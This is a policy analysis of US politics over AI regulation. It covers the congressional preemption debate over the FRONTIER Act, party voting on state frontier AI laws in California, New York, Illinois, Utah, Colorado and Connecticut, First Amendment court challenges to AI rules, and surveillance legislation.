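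Compliance cost would be a better argument for overriding state AI laws if many more states passed differing laws than it is at present. If each separate state law cost a very large developer $5 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, three laws would cost $15 million and fifty different laws would cost $250 million. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. The cost of three laws would equal less than 0.5% of that annual spending, and the cost of fifty would equal about 7.5%. These figures leave out delays, which could matter more than fees.

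CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the result depends heavily on CCIA's assumption that state laws are slowing adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use in judging a bill that overrides only rules on catastrophic risk. Similarly, the burden on small businesses may be a good reason to simplify rules on the use of AI, but the main duties in frontier laws fall on companies that can afford enormous training runs.

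Supporters also argue that state rules could cost the United States its lead over China, but this would require the rules to slow the leading developers significantly. Publishing a safety plan and paying for an audit take staff time but do not stop a company from training a model. A power to halt a model could, but the FRONTIER Act itself would create one, and its three Republican sponsors evidently accept that some dangers justify slowing an American company. Competition with China is a stronger reason to block state rules that delay releases than to block those that require information.

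According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued in May that Congress should act soon because preemption gets harder as states pass more laws. The federal proposals later narrowed, which fits his argument. The June draft covered all laws on model development, the July bill covered three subjects, and the November version covered only the weaker laws on those subjects. But the election alone could explain the November change.

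### Can Congress replace the states?

Opponents of preemption argue that Congress has a poor record of passing technology laws, so overriding the states could leave the public without protections. The evidence for that poor record is strong. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, said in September that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor. The opponents' argument was strongest against the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state protections without creating federal ones. It is weaker against Obernolte and Trahan's texts, which would create federal protections at the same time as removing state ones.

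Congressional inaction could still be a problem after a law passes, and its effect would depend heavily on whether the law has an end date. Under the June draft, states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing for three years. Broadband Breakfast reports that the federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, objected in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill has no end date, so states would regain their powers only if Congress voted to return them. Commerce officials could update what safety plans must contain and raise the size thresholds, but could not lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law.

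Opponents of preemption also describe the states as a backstop when Congress fails. Three states have passed frontier AI laws, which supports this view. But states can give in to pressure. Broadband Breakfast reports that Fiefia's bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Colorado weakened its law during litigation.

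A state's frontier AI law can also protect people elsewhere, because developers usually train one model for the whole country. California's rules may make a model safer for someone in Texas, even though Texans had no vote on them. This is a good reason for Congress to set standards for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't justify weak standards. It also explains how Fiefia can want federal rules on catastrophic risk while opposing broad preemption.

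### Divisions within each party

After his dispute with the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. One primary can't show that voters chose him because of AI, but it is evidence that a Republican can defy the administration on this subject and still win a primary. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit* (2026) reports that 36 state attorneys general signed a statement against broad preemption, which is more attorneys general than either party had.

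Democrats are divided too. Trahan, Scott Peters and a third Democrat sponsored a bill that would override state laws, and Peters praised it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called preemption a "generational mistake" in June, and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Among Democratic governors, Colorado's Jared Polis signed the weaker replacement for his state's AI Act, while Connecticut's Ned Lamont signed a broad law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

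Party still influences politicians' views on preemption. The White House and most of the best-known advocates of preemption are Republican, and Democrats moved the FRONTIER Act towards stronger state powers after winning the House. But party alone is not enough to predict a politician's view of a particular preemption clause. It also helps to know whether they hold state or federal office and what the clause offers in return.

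### What caused the delay

Party conflict was probably not the main reason the FRONTIER Act was delayed before the election. The bill had three sponsors from each party, and Obernolte was part of the Republican leadership that controlled the House. In September, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson may have wanted to avoid a vote that would divide his members shortly before the election, but there is no direct evidence of this.

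Committees and the calendar probably caused more delay. Even after the split, the FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors introduced it only weeks before the campaign season, and a recess followed. Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one. The July text therefore had about five months to clear two committees, pass both chambers and be signed by the president, and few major bills move that fast, regardless of who supports them.

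Technology companies lobbied for one national standard, while safety groups and state officials lobbied against losing state laws. In the seven weeks between the draft and the bill, this lobbying seems to have changed the text more than it delayed it. Some of the changes made the bill easier to support, but no wording of the preemption clause can satisfy both sides, because they want opposite things from it.

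The moratorium failed because Republicans were divided, but party conflict played a larger part in some of the other attempts. Democrats had enough Senate votes to keep preemption out of the 2025 defence bill. Disagreement between the parties will probably matter more in 2027, when Democrats control the text of legislation, Trump can veto it, and the two legislators who wrote the leading bill may no longer support the same version. At a debate on 1 December, Butler did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

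## State laws on frontier AI: who voted for them and why they passed

While Congress argued over preemption, California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, and Illinois did so in 2026. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states, so they did not need Republican votes. Republican support ranged from four votes in the California Assembly to every Republican vote cast in the Illinois House. In California and New York, the hardest bargaining was between Democratic legislators and Democratic governors who wanted lighter rules.

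### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill would also have required risk assessments and outside audits, created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). The state could therefore have punished a company for releasing a dangerous model as well as for hiding its risks.

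The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024. Wiener then took advice from the industry and dropped a planned Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16, and the Senate approved the changes 30–9. Although the bill was now milder, the number of senators against it had risen from one to nine, perhaps because more companies had come out against it by then.

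Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it that September. In his veto message, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) quotes, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an analysis of what AI systems can do and how they are developing. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

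Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed many of those recommendations. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those that also earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat.

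SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on risky releases and no oversight board. One version of the bill required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but Senator Scott Wiener also dropped that before the final votes. Each company chooses its own safety measures, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish its safety plan or follow it. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to the bill's full duties. Wiener's office described the bill as turning the developers' voluntary commitments into law. Companies that already kept those commitments would have little extra to do, and their competitors could no longer save money by ignoring the commitments.

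The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, with all ten Republicans in favour. At that stage the bill only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, so senators were not voting on frontier safety rules. An early committee analysis recorded no opposition to the bill.

Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports in July, after the experts had reported, and Republican support soon fell. Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025) shows that all three Republicans on one Assembly committee voted for the bill on 1 July. On 16 July, one of the four Republicans on the next committee voted for it and the other three did not vote, according to Plural Policy's record.

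The full California Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 in September. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) lists votes by name but not by party. Matching names to parties gives 55 Democrats in favour and none against, while four Republicans voted yes, seven voted no and nine did not vote. A bill needs 41 yes votes in the 80-member Assembly however many members take part, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. One Republican, Ali Macedo, supported the bill in committee on 1 July but opposed it on the floor. The Senate then approved the new text 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

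SB 53 had mainly Democratic support by the time it regulated frontier developers. The timing suggests that it lost Republican votes because of the new duties. But the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and six other business organisations had also publicly opposed it by September, and Republicans may have been responding to them.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as good for both innovation and public safety. The law stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's Democrats thus accepted the case for a single standard within their state, though many Democrats in Congress reject it for the country.

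### New York: a rewrite after passage

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

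A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it afterwards. City & State New York (2025) reports that Governor Hochul at first treated her rewrite of the RAISE Act as her best offer, which legislators could not accept. They eventually won back some of what she had removed, and she signed the bill on 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces part of her memo on the agreement, including the promise of a new state office to receive developers' incident reports.

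The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced much of the original text with California's language. They added a revenue threshold and lowered the penalties, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) says large technology companies spent millions of dollars lobbying against the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support after Hochul signed the bill, according to an encyclopaedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

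The state Senate passed the amendments 58–1 in January 2026. Democrats held 41 of its 63 seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans voted yes. The original RAISE Act was already law by then, and rejecting the amendments would have left that stricter version in place. Even a senator who wanted no rules at all had a reason to vote for them, so the margin may overstate how broadly senators agreed on regulating frontier AI.

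Hochul's defence of the RAISE Act was more partisan than the vote on it. When she signed it, soon after Trump's order against state AI laws, she wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI." A Democratic governor can gain support at home by defying a Republican president, which may have helped the act survive even though Hochul also wanted to weaken it.

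### Illinois: audits with Republican votes

Illinois's law went further than California's or New York's and won more Republican support than California's. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. California had dropped this requirement from SB 53, and Illinois was the first state to adopt it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

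In May 2026, the House passed SB 315 by 110–0 and the Senate passed it by 52–5, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). Democrats held 78 seats in the House and 40 in the Senate, so at least 32 of the 40 House Republicans and 12 of the 19 Republican senators voted yes. Unlike New York's senators in January, these legislators were choosing between this law and no state law on frontier AI.

The sponsors had made several concessions. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. They clarified who could conduct an audit, what it should include and how auditors must protect trade secrets. Another made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1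 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's audit duty applies to developers from 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers also pay fees to cover the scheme's running costs. California's justice department, by contrast, expected to need eight more staff and about $2 million a year of public money to enforce SB 53.

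Fees and clearer audits may have made it easier for Republicans to support the bill. It probably also helped that California and New York had acted first. By May 2026, large developers already had to publish safety plans in California and were preparing to do so in New York, so Illinois was adding an audit to duties they would have had anyway. A Republican could vote for the bill without expecting it to change much for the industry. The legislature's records don't show how much each of these reasons mattered.

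Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its supporters wanted to help build a national standard in the absence of a federal one, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Lawyers who advise businesses disagree about whether they have succeeded. Levi and colleagues call the law part of an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three states' laws "essentially a national framework". Crowell & Moring's description fits the Illinois law better, since most of it is modelled on the other two states' laws.

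### Utah, Texas and Florida

No Republican-led state has passed a frontier AI law, but Utah came close enough for the White House to intervene. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The conservative Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) praised the bill because it created no new agency and gave private citizens no right to sue. A House committee approved it unanimously, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

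On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the Republican leader of the Utah Senate a memo opposing HB 286. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, 2026) is one sentence long and rejects the bill as "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It names no clause that the White House wanted changed, so the bill's sponsor, Fiefia, had nothing to negotiate over.

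Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader in the Utah House, later moved to set the bill aside, and the House never took a final vote. Broadband Breakfast says the bill failed in the state Senate, but the radio station's account is more detailed. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". The unanimous committee vote makes her explanation plausible, although many bills that clear a committee fail later for other reasons.

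Many Republicans outside Washington objected to Trump's pressure. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, argued that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). In March, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to relent. They cited exceptions in his December order, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), and argued that state action was consistent with conservative principles and his goals for innovation. Meanwhile, Utah's bills on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships kept advancing.

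Texas and Florida concentrated on how people use AI. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, bans developing or using AI systems with intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Its Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, had first proposed a much broader bill that resembled Colorado's law. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI bill of rights" in December 2025, whose main provisions included parental controls over children's use of chatbots. He insisted that an executive order could not stop states from legislating.

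White House opposition probably matters most in states that Republicans govern. Hochul had little to lose by ignoring Trump, but Utah's Republican leaders risked a quarrel with a president most of their voters support. Without the memo, Utah, one of the most Republican states in the country, might have enacted a law too. The list of enacted laws may therefore make frontier safety look more like a Democratic cause than it is among state legislators.

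### Colorado and Connecticut: duties to prevent discrimination

If anti-discrimination rules divide the parties more than safety disclosure does, bills should win more Republican votes once sponsors remove those rules. This happened in Colorado and Connecticut in 2026, but other things changed at the same time.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. They had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which broadly means unlawful unequal treatment or effects caused by an automated system. They also had to run risk-management programmes, assess each system's impact, notify consumers and let them correct errors and appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators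 to revisit it. They could not agree on a revision in 2025 and postponed the Act instead. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 after xAI sued, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), but no court had decided whether the Act was lawful.

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. The law that replaced it in May 2026, SB 189, requires companies to keep records and inform consumers when automated tools materially influence such decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). SB 189 drops the requirement that companies look for discrimination in advance and addresses it only after the event. It also voids any contract clause under which one company would pay for another's discriminatory use of AI, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

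KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that SB 189 passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1. At least 14 of the 22 House Republicans and 11 of the 12 Republican senators voted yes. As in New York, they were voting to weaken an existing law. The Democratic sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had wanted stronger protections and concluded that "everybody lost and everybody won."

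Connecticut is better evidence of agreement because it had no comparable law to weaken. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, worked on AI legislation for three years. His first two bills began as broad rules against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, health care and housing, according to Pluribus News. The Senate passed both, but the House did not take up the 2025 bill because Ned Lamont, the Democratic governor, threatened to veto it.

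Maroney reached a deal with Lamont in 2026. The resulting law, SB 5, requires employers to tell workers and job applicants when they use AI in decisions about them. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that its employment rules rely on disclosure, require no risk assessments and do not address "algorithmic discrimination". Other parts of the law protect children who use chatbots and, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026), whistleblowers at frontier developers.

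The House passed SB 5 by 131–17, with only Republicans against, and the Senate passed it by 32–4, according to Keating (2026). Even so, at least 29 of the 49 House Republicans and 7 of the 11 Republican senators must have voted for it. CT Mirror reports that Bill Buckbee, one of the bill's Republican critics, doubted that a state could do much to regulate the internet. Dropping the discrimination rules could not have answered that objection, because it applies to state regulation in general.

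These cases suggest that requirements to prevent discrimination are harder to pass than disclosure requirements, but they don't show that Republicans were the main obstacle. Democratic governors had reservations in both states, and Democrats had enough seats to pass a bill that their governor would sign. Disclosure requirements also met resistance. Connecticut's 2025 bill would have required companies to reveal their use of AI, according to CT Mirror (2025), and Lamont still feared it would damage the state's technology sector.

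Colorado's original duties also covered far more companies than any frontier law does. A rule for everyone who uses AI in hiring affects employers in every legislator's district, while SB 53 affects a few very large developers. Republicans and cautious Democrats may have objected mostly to the number of businesses involved. A fair test would compare votes on two bills that covered the same companies, one requiring them to prevent discrimination and the other only to disclose what they do, but no state has voted on such a pair.

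Texas's AI law suggests that many Republicans object to requiring companies to check for discrimination. Republicans there accepted a ban on intentional discrimination, but the law specifies that an unequal effect alone does not prove intent. A company can therefore comply without measuring how its system treats different groups, whereas Colorado's original Act would have required it to check.

### What went with support from both parties

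The table compares the main bills. Where it gives a minimum number of Republican votes, that minimum is the total votes in favour minus the number of Democratic seats in that chamber, so the true number may be higher.

| Law | Main duties | Party control of the state | Votes | Concessions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases | Democratic | Assembly 48–16; Senate 30–9 | Frontier Model Division and perjury penalty removed |
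| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Democratic | Assembly: Democrats 55–0, Republicans 4–7; Senate 29–8 | Audits removed |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Similar to SB 53, with a new state office | Democratic | Senate 58–1, with at least 17 Republicans in favour | Revenue threshold, lower penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Similar to SB 53, with a yearly independent audit | Democratic | House 110–0, with at least 32 Republicans in favour; Senate 52–5, with at least 12 | Audits from 2028, no private lawsuits |
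| Utah HB 286 (2026, failed) | Published safety and child-protection plans, incident reports | Republican | Unanimous in a House committee; no final vote | No new agency, no private lawsuits |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Notice of AI in employment decisions, chatbot rules for children, whistleblower protection | Democratic | House 131–17, with at least 29 Republicans in favour; Senate 32–4, with at least 7 | No duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination |
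| Colorado SB 189 (2026) | Notice, record-keeping and appeals for automated decisions | Democratic | House 57–6, with at least 14 Republicans in favour; Senate 34–1, with at least 11 | Duty of care and impact assessments removed |

The bills that won Republican votes mostly require companies to disclose what they do, without restricting what they can release. Illinois and Utah ruled out private lawsuits, which many Republicans oppose because they fear trial lawyers will profit from them. The Utah and Connecticut bills also covered child safety, which gave Republicans a reason to regulate that was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

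But none of these features guarantees support. SB 53 relied on disclosure and exempted small companies from its main duties, but only a fifth of Assembly Republicans voted for it. The Illinois bill required audits and still won a much larger share of Republican votes, so stricter rules do not always reduce Republican support. In Illinois, Senate Republicans had helped to shape the audit rules, and at least one large developer had asked for changes to the bill. In California, business groups were still opposing SB 53 days before the vote.

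Large majorities are also easier to get when one party controls the state. Once Democrats had the votes to pass Illinois's SB 315, a Republican who voted no could not stop it and would have had to explain the vote to constituents who want AI regulated. Some of the 110 House votes for the bill may have come from members who would not have supported it if their votes had decided the outcome. California's SB 53 would have passed without its four Republican votes, so it is evidence of what Democrats can agree on among themselves. Sponsors in Congress cannot rely on one party's votes, so a frontier law from a state with a Republican or divided government would be a much better guide to what Congress could pass. By December 2026, no such state had enacted one.

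## Court cases and government orders on speech, surveillance and AI

A court can stop a state from enforcing an AI law even if both parties voted for it. Most challenges to such laws rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A president can also pressure AI companies without a new law, by deciding what the government buys. The Trump administration did this to Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

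### Different fears

Many Democrats worry most about discrimination and about surveillance by the police and immigration authorities. In 2025 Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement to stop using a phone app that identifies people by their faces. Many Republicans worry more about censorship and political bias. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked technology companies in March 2025 whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. Later that year Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its Gemma model had generated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her, which she described as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives.

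One law could in principle address both parties' fears. The parties disagree more about remedies. To check a hiring program for discrimination, someone has to decide which differences in its results are unfair. A Republican who expects officials to decide this may see the check as political control, and a Democrat may see a test for political bias designed by the Trump administration the same way.

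Civil liberties groups and libertarians object to parts of both parties' programmes and disagree with each other. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) defends a California law against election deepfakes. FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supports the plaintiffs who sued over California's deepfake rules. EPIC works mainly on privacy and FIRE on free speech, so they disagree about a rule that protects people from fake recordings by restricting what others may publish.

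### The First Amendment argument against AI rules

A company that challenges an AI rule under the First Amendment must first show that the rule restricts speech. This is easy to show for a law about videos but harder for a law about chatbots, because no person chose the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide and rejected the company's free-speech defence "at least for now", according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025). The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on that defence.

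Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that restricting a chatbot's answers interferes with users' freedom to receive information. That argument could succeed even if a chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own. If courts gave chatbot answers no free-speech protection, a government of either party could dictate their political content. Full protection, however, might lead courts to block many lawsuits over harmful answers, as well as parts of bills on children's chatbots such as the CHATBOT Act.

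Courts next ask whether the rule depends on the content of the speech. If it does, the government usually has to show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would work. Few laws pass this test. *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (Lyons, 2025) explains that California's AB 2839 prohibited "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or video about elections. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee sued. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez accepted that deepfakes could threaten elections but barred California from enforcing the law, according to The Washington Times (2025).

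Free-speech lawyers often argue that candidates can answer a deepfake by exposing it, which restricts speech less than a ban. This works badly if the video appears the night before an election, too late for the candidate to reply. But a ban written for that case would also restrict jokes and honest exaggeration unless officials could reliably distinguish them from deception. California tried to protect satire by allowing it with a disclaimer, but the disclaimer may spoil the joke.

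Mendez also ruled against AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes. He found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. In their March 2026 reply, the challengers argued that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

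A rule that applies regardless of content faces an easier test in court but must still fit its purpose. *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (Goldman, 2026) describes an Arkansas law that required social media platforms to turn off most notifications to children at night. The judge agreed that protecting children's sleep was a good reason for a rule but found this one poorly designed to do that.

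The same Arkansas law prohibited practices that "evoke any addiction" in a child, including contact with online bots that appear human. The judge found this clause too vague, partly because a platform could be liable over a single child even if it could not have known about the effect. AI rules in general are prone to vagueness because legislators often write them before anyone knows how to measure the harm. The more precise duties in frontier AI laws, such as incident reporting, are less open to this objection.

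Governments also restrict speech when they force a company to publish a message. In November 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a Colorado law requiring social media companies to tell minors about their platforms' health effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). A year later NetChoice, the trade group that brought the Colorado case, sued New York over a similar law. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls the required warnings an attempt to make websites speak for the state.

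These cases matter for frontier AI because most state frontier laws work through disclosure. Courts are usually more lenient when a company has to publish plain facts about its own product than when it has to repeat a claim it disputes. A duty to publish an existing safety plan is closer to publishing plain facts, while a duty to assess catastrophic risk is more open to legal challenge because it requires an opinion on a subject experts disagree about. California lets developers write that opinion themselves, which makes its law easier to defend than one that dictates the wording.

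Free-speech objections have not stopped every AI law. Under a new state law, Minnesota can fine technology companies whose products create nude images of real people in violation of its terms. In September 2026 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while Elon Musk's xAI challenges it, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports. His refusal doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional, but a state has an easier case when it protects an identifiable victim from a sexual image than when it polices claims about politicians.

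Courts have ruled against laws that Democrats wrote in California and Colorado and that Republicans wrote in Arkansas. The First Amendment is most likely to block a law that restricts political content. It is more likely to reshape than block a law on safety or children, because legislators can replace a vague duty with a specific one, or a scripted warning with a factual report. The narrower text often also costs companies less, which may help sponsors in a divided legislature.

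### Would a test for neutrality protect speech?

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes indicating when an answer is uncertain. The second is neutrality, which means that developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless users ask for those judgements or can easily see them. Developers can show that they comply by disclosing the instructions they give a model or the results of their tests.

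The order applies only to government purchases, which makes it easier to defend in court. Like other customers, a government can choose what it buys, and a tax office has good reason to avoid a chatbot that campaigns for a party. But a developer that sells one model to everybody might change it for everybody to keep a federal contract. Developers can avoid this by making a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did for national security users.

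The order falls short of its own standard of neutrality because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and names no conservative equivalent. A company trying to keep its contracts might therefore fix only the answers that lean left. The next president could keep the order's principles but change which ideologies it names as examples.

Blackburn's draft AI bill from March 2026 would go further by requiring outside audits of high-risk AI systems for bias against political viewpoints or affiliations, including systems that the government never buys. A serious argument for these audits is that they could show whether a model treats one party's supporters differently from the other's, which a person who asks one question at a time can't tell.

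Some kinds of bias are much easier to audit than others. Suppose an auditor asks a model for 100 poems in praise of Democratic politicians and 100 in praise of Republicans, and it refuses 5 of the first and 40 of the second. The auditor can report that gap without deciding who deserves praise. But if the auditor asks who won the 2020 election, treating both answers equally would mean presenting a false claim as reasonable. An auditor approved by the government then has to decide which disputes have a correct answer.

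Republican laws in Florida and Texas tried to stop social media platforms from removing political content. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts in 2024 while indicating that content moderation is protected speech. *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the judge in the Florida case reaffirmed this protection in June 2026, although he sent the case to trial. If courts come to see training a model as a similar editorial choice, a law that punishes developers for unbalanced models would restrict their speech.

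A neutrality test can help users if its results are public and users remain free to choose another product. It starts to restrict speech once the government can penalise a developer for its model's answers. Voters of both parties seem to see this danger, since about seven in ten in each were convinced by the argument that officials could use AI tests to build in their own bias. Under the federal order, the only penalty is the loss of government business, but that loss can be heavy, as it was for Anthropic in a different dispute.

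### Surveillance votes that divide both parties

Concern about surveillance produces unusual alliances between Republicans and Democrats. At a House hearing on facial recognition in 2019, the Republican Jim Jordan and the Democratic chair, Elijah Cummings, both called for limits. The Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Republican John Kennedy have sponsored a Senate bill to restrict face scans at airports. These proposals, like Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition, would limit public bodies but not private companies.

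Another dispute concerns personal data that the government buys. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records collected from phone apps, and federal agencies have bought them without a warrant. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped these warrantless purchases. 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats voted for the bill, but it did not become law.

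Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. They also collect messages from Americans who communicate with those foreigners, and the FBI can search the results for a particular American. In April 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant for most such searches failed on a tie, 212 to 212. About 60% of voting Republicans supported it, and about 60% of voting Democrats opposed it.

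Opponents argued that a warrant requirement would slow investigations into terrorism and espionage, and that agents often don't have enough evidence for a warrant when they start searching. Supporters replied that an American's messages deserve the same protection whether or not the other person is a foreigner. Each side had members of both parties, so party conflict doesn't explain the amendment's failure.

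Control of the White House probably still influenced the vote. President Biden opposed the warrant requirement, while Trump, then a candidate, had urged Republicans to "kill" the surveillance law because he believed officials had used it against him. Congress extended Section 702 for only two years, so the debate reopened in 2026 under a Republican president, which gave Democrats more reason to support a warrant requirement and some Republicans less.

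AI makes both disputes more important because it removes a practical limit on surveillance. An agency may hold millions of location records but have too few analysts to look at most of them. A language model with access to the records could assemble a profile of each person using only legally acquired data. Existing law mostly controls how the government gets information, and does much less to limit how thoroughly agencies may analyse what they already have.

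### The limits Anthropic kept

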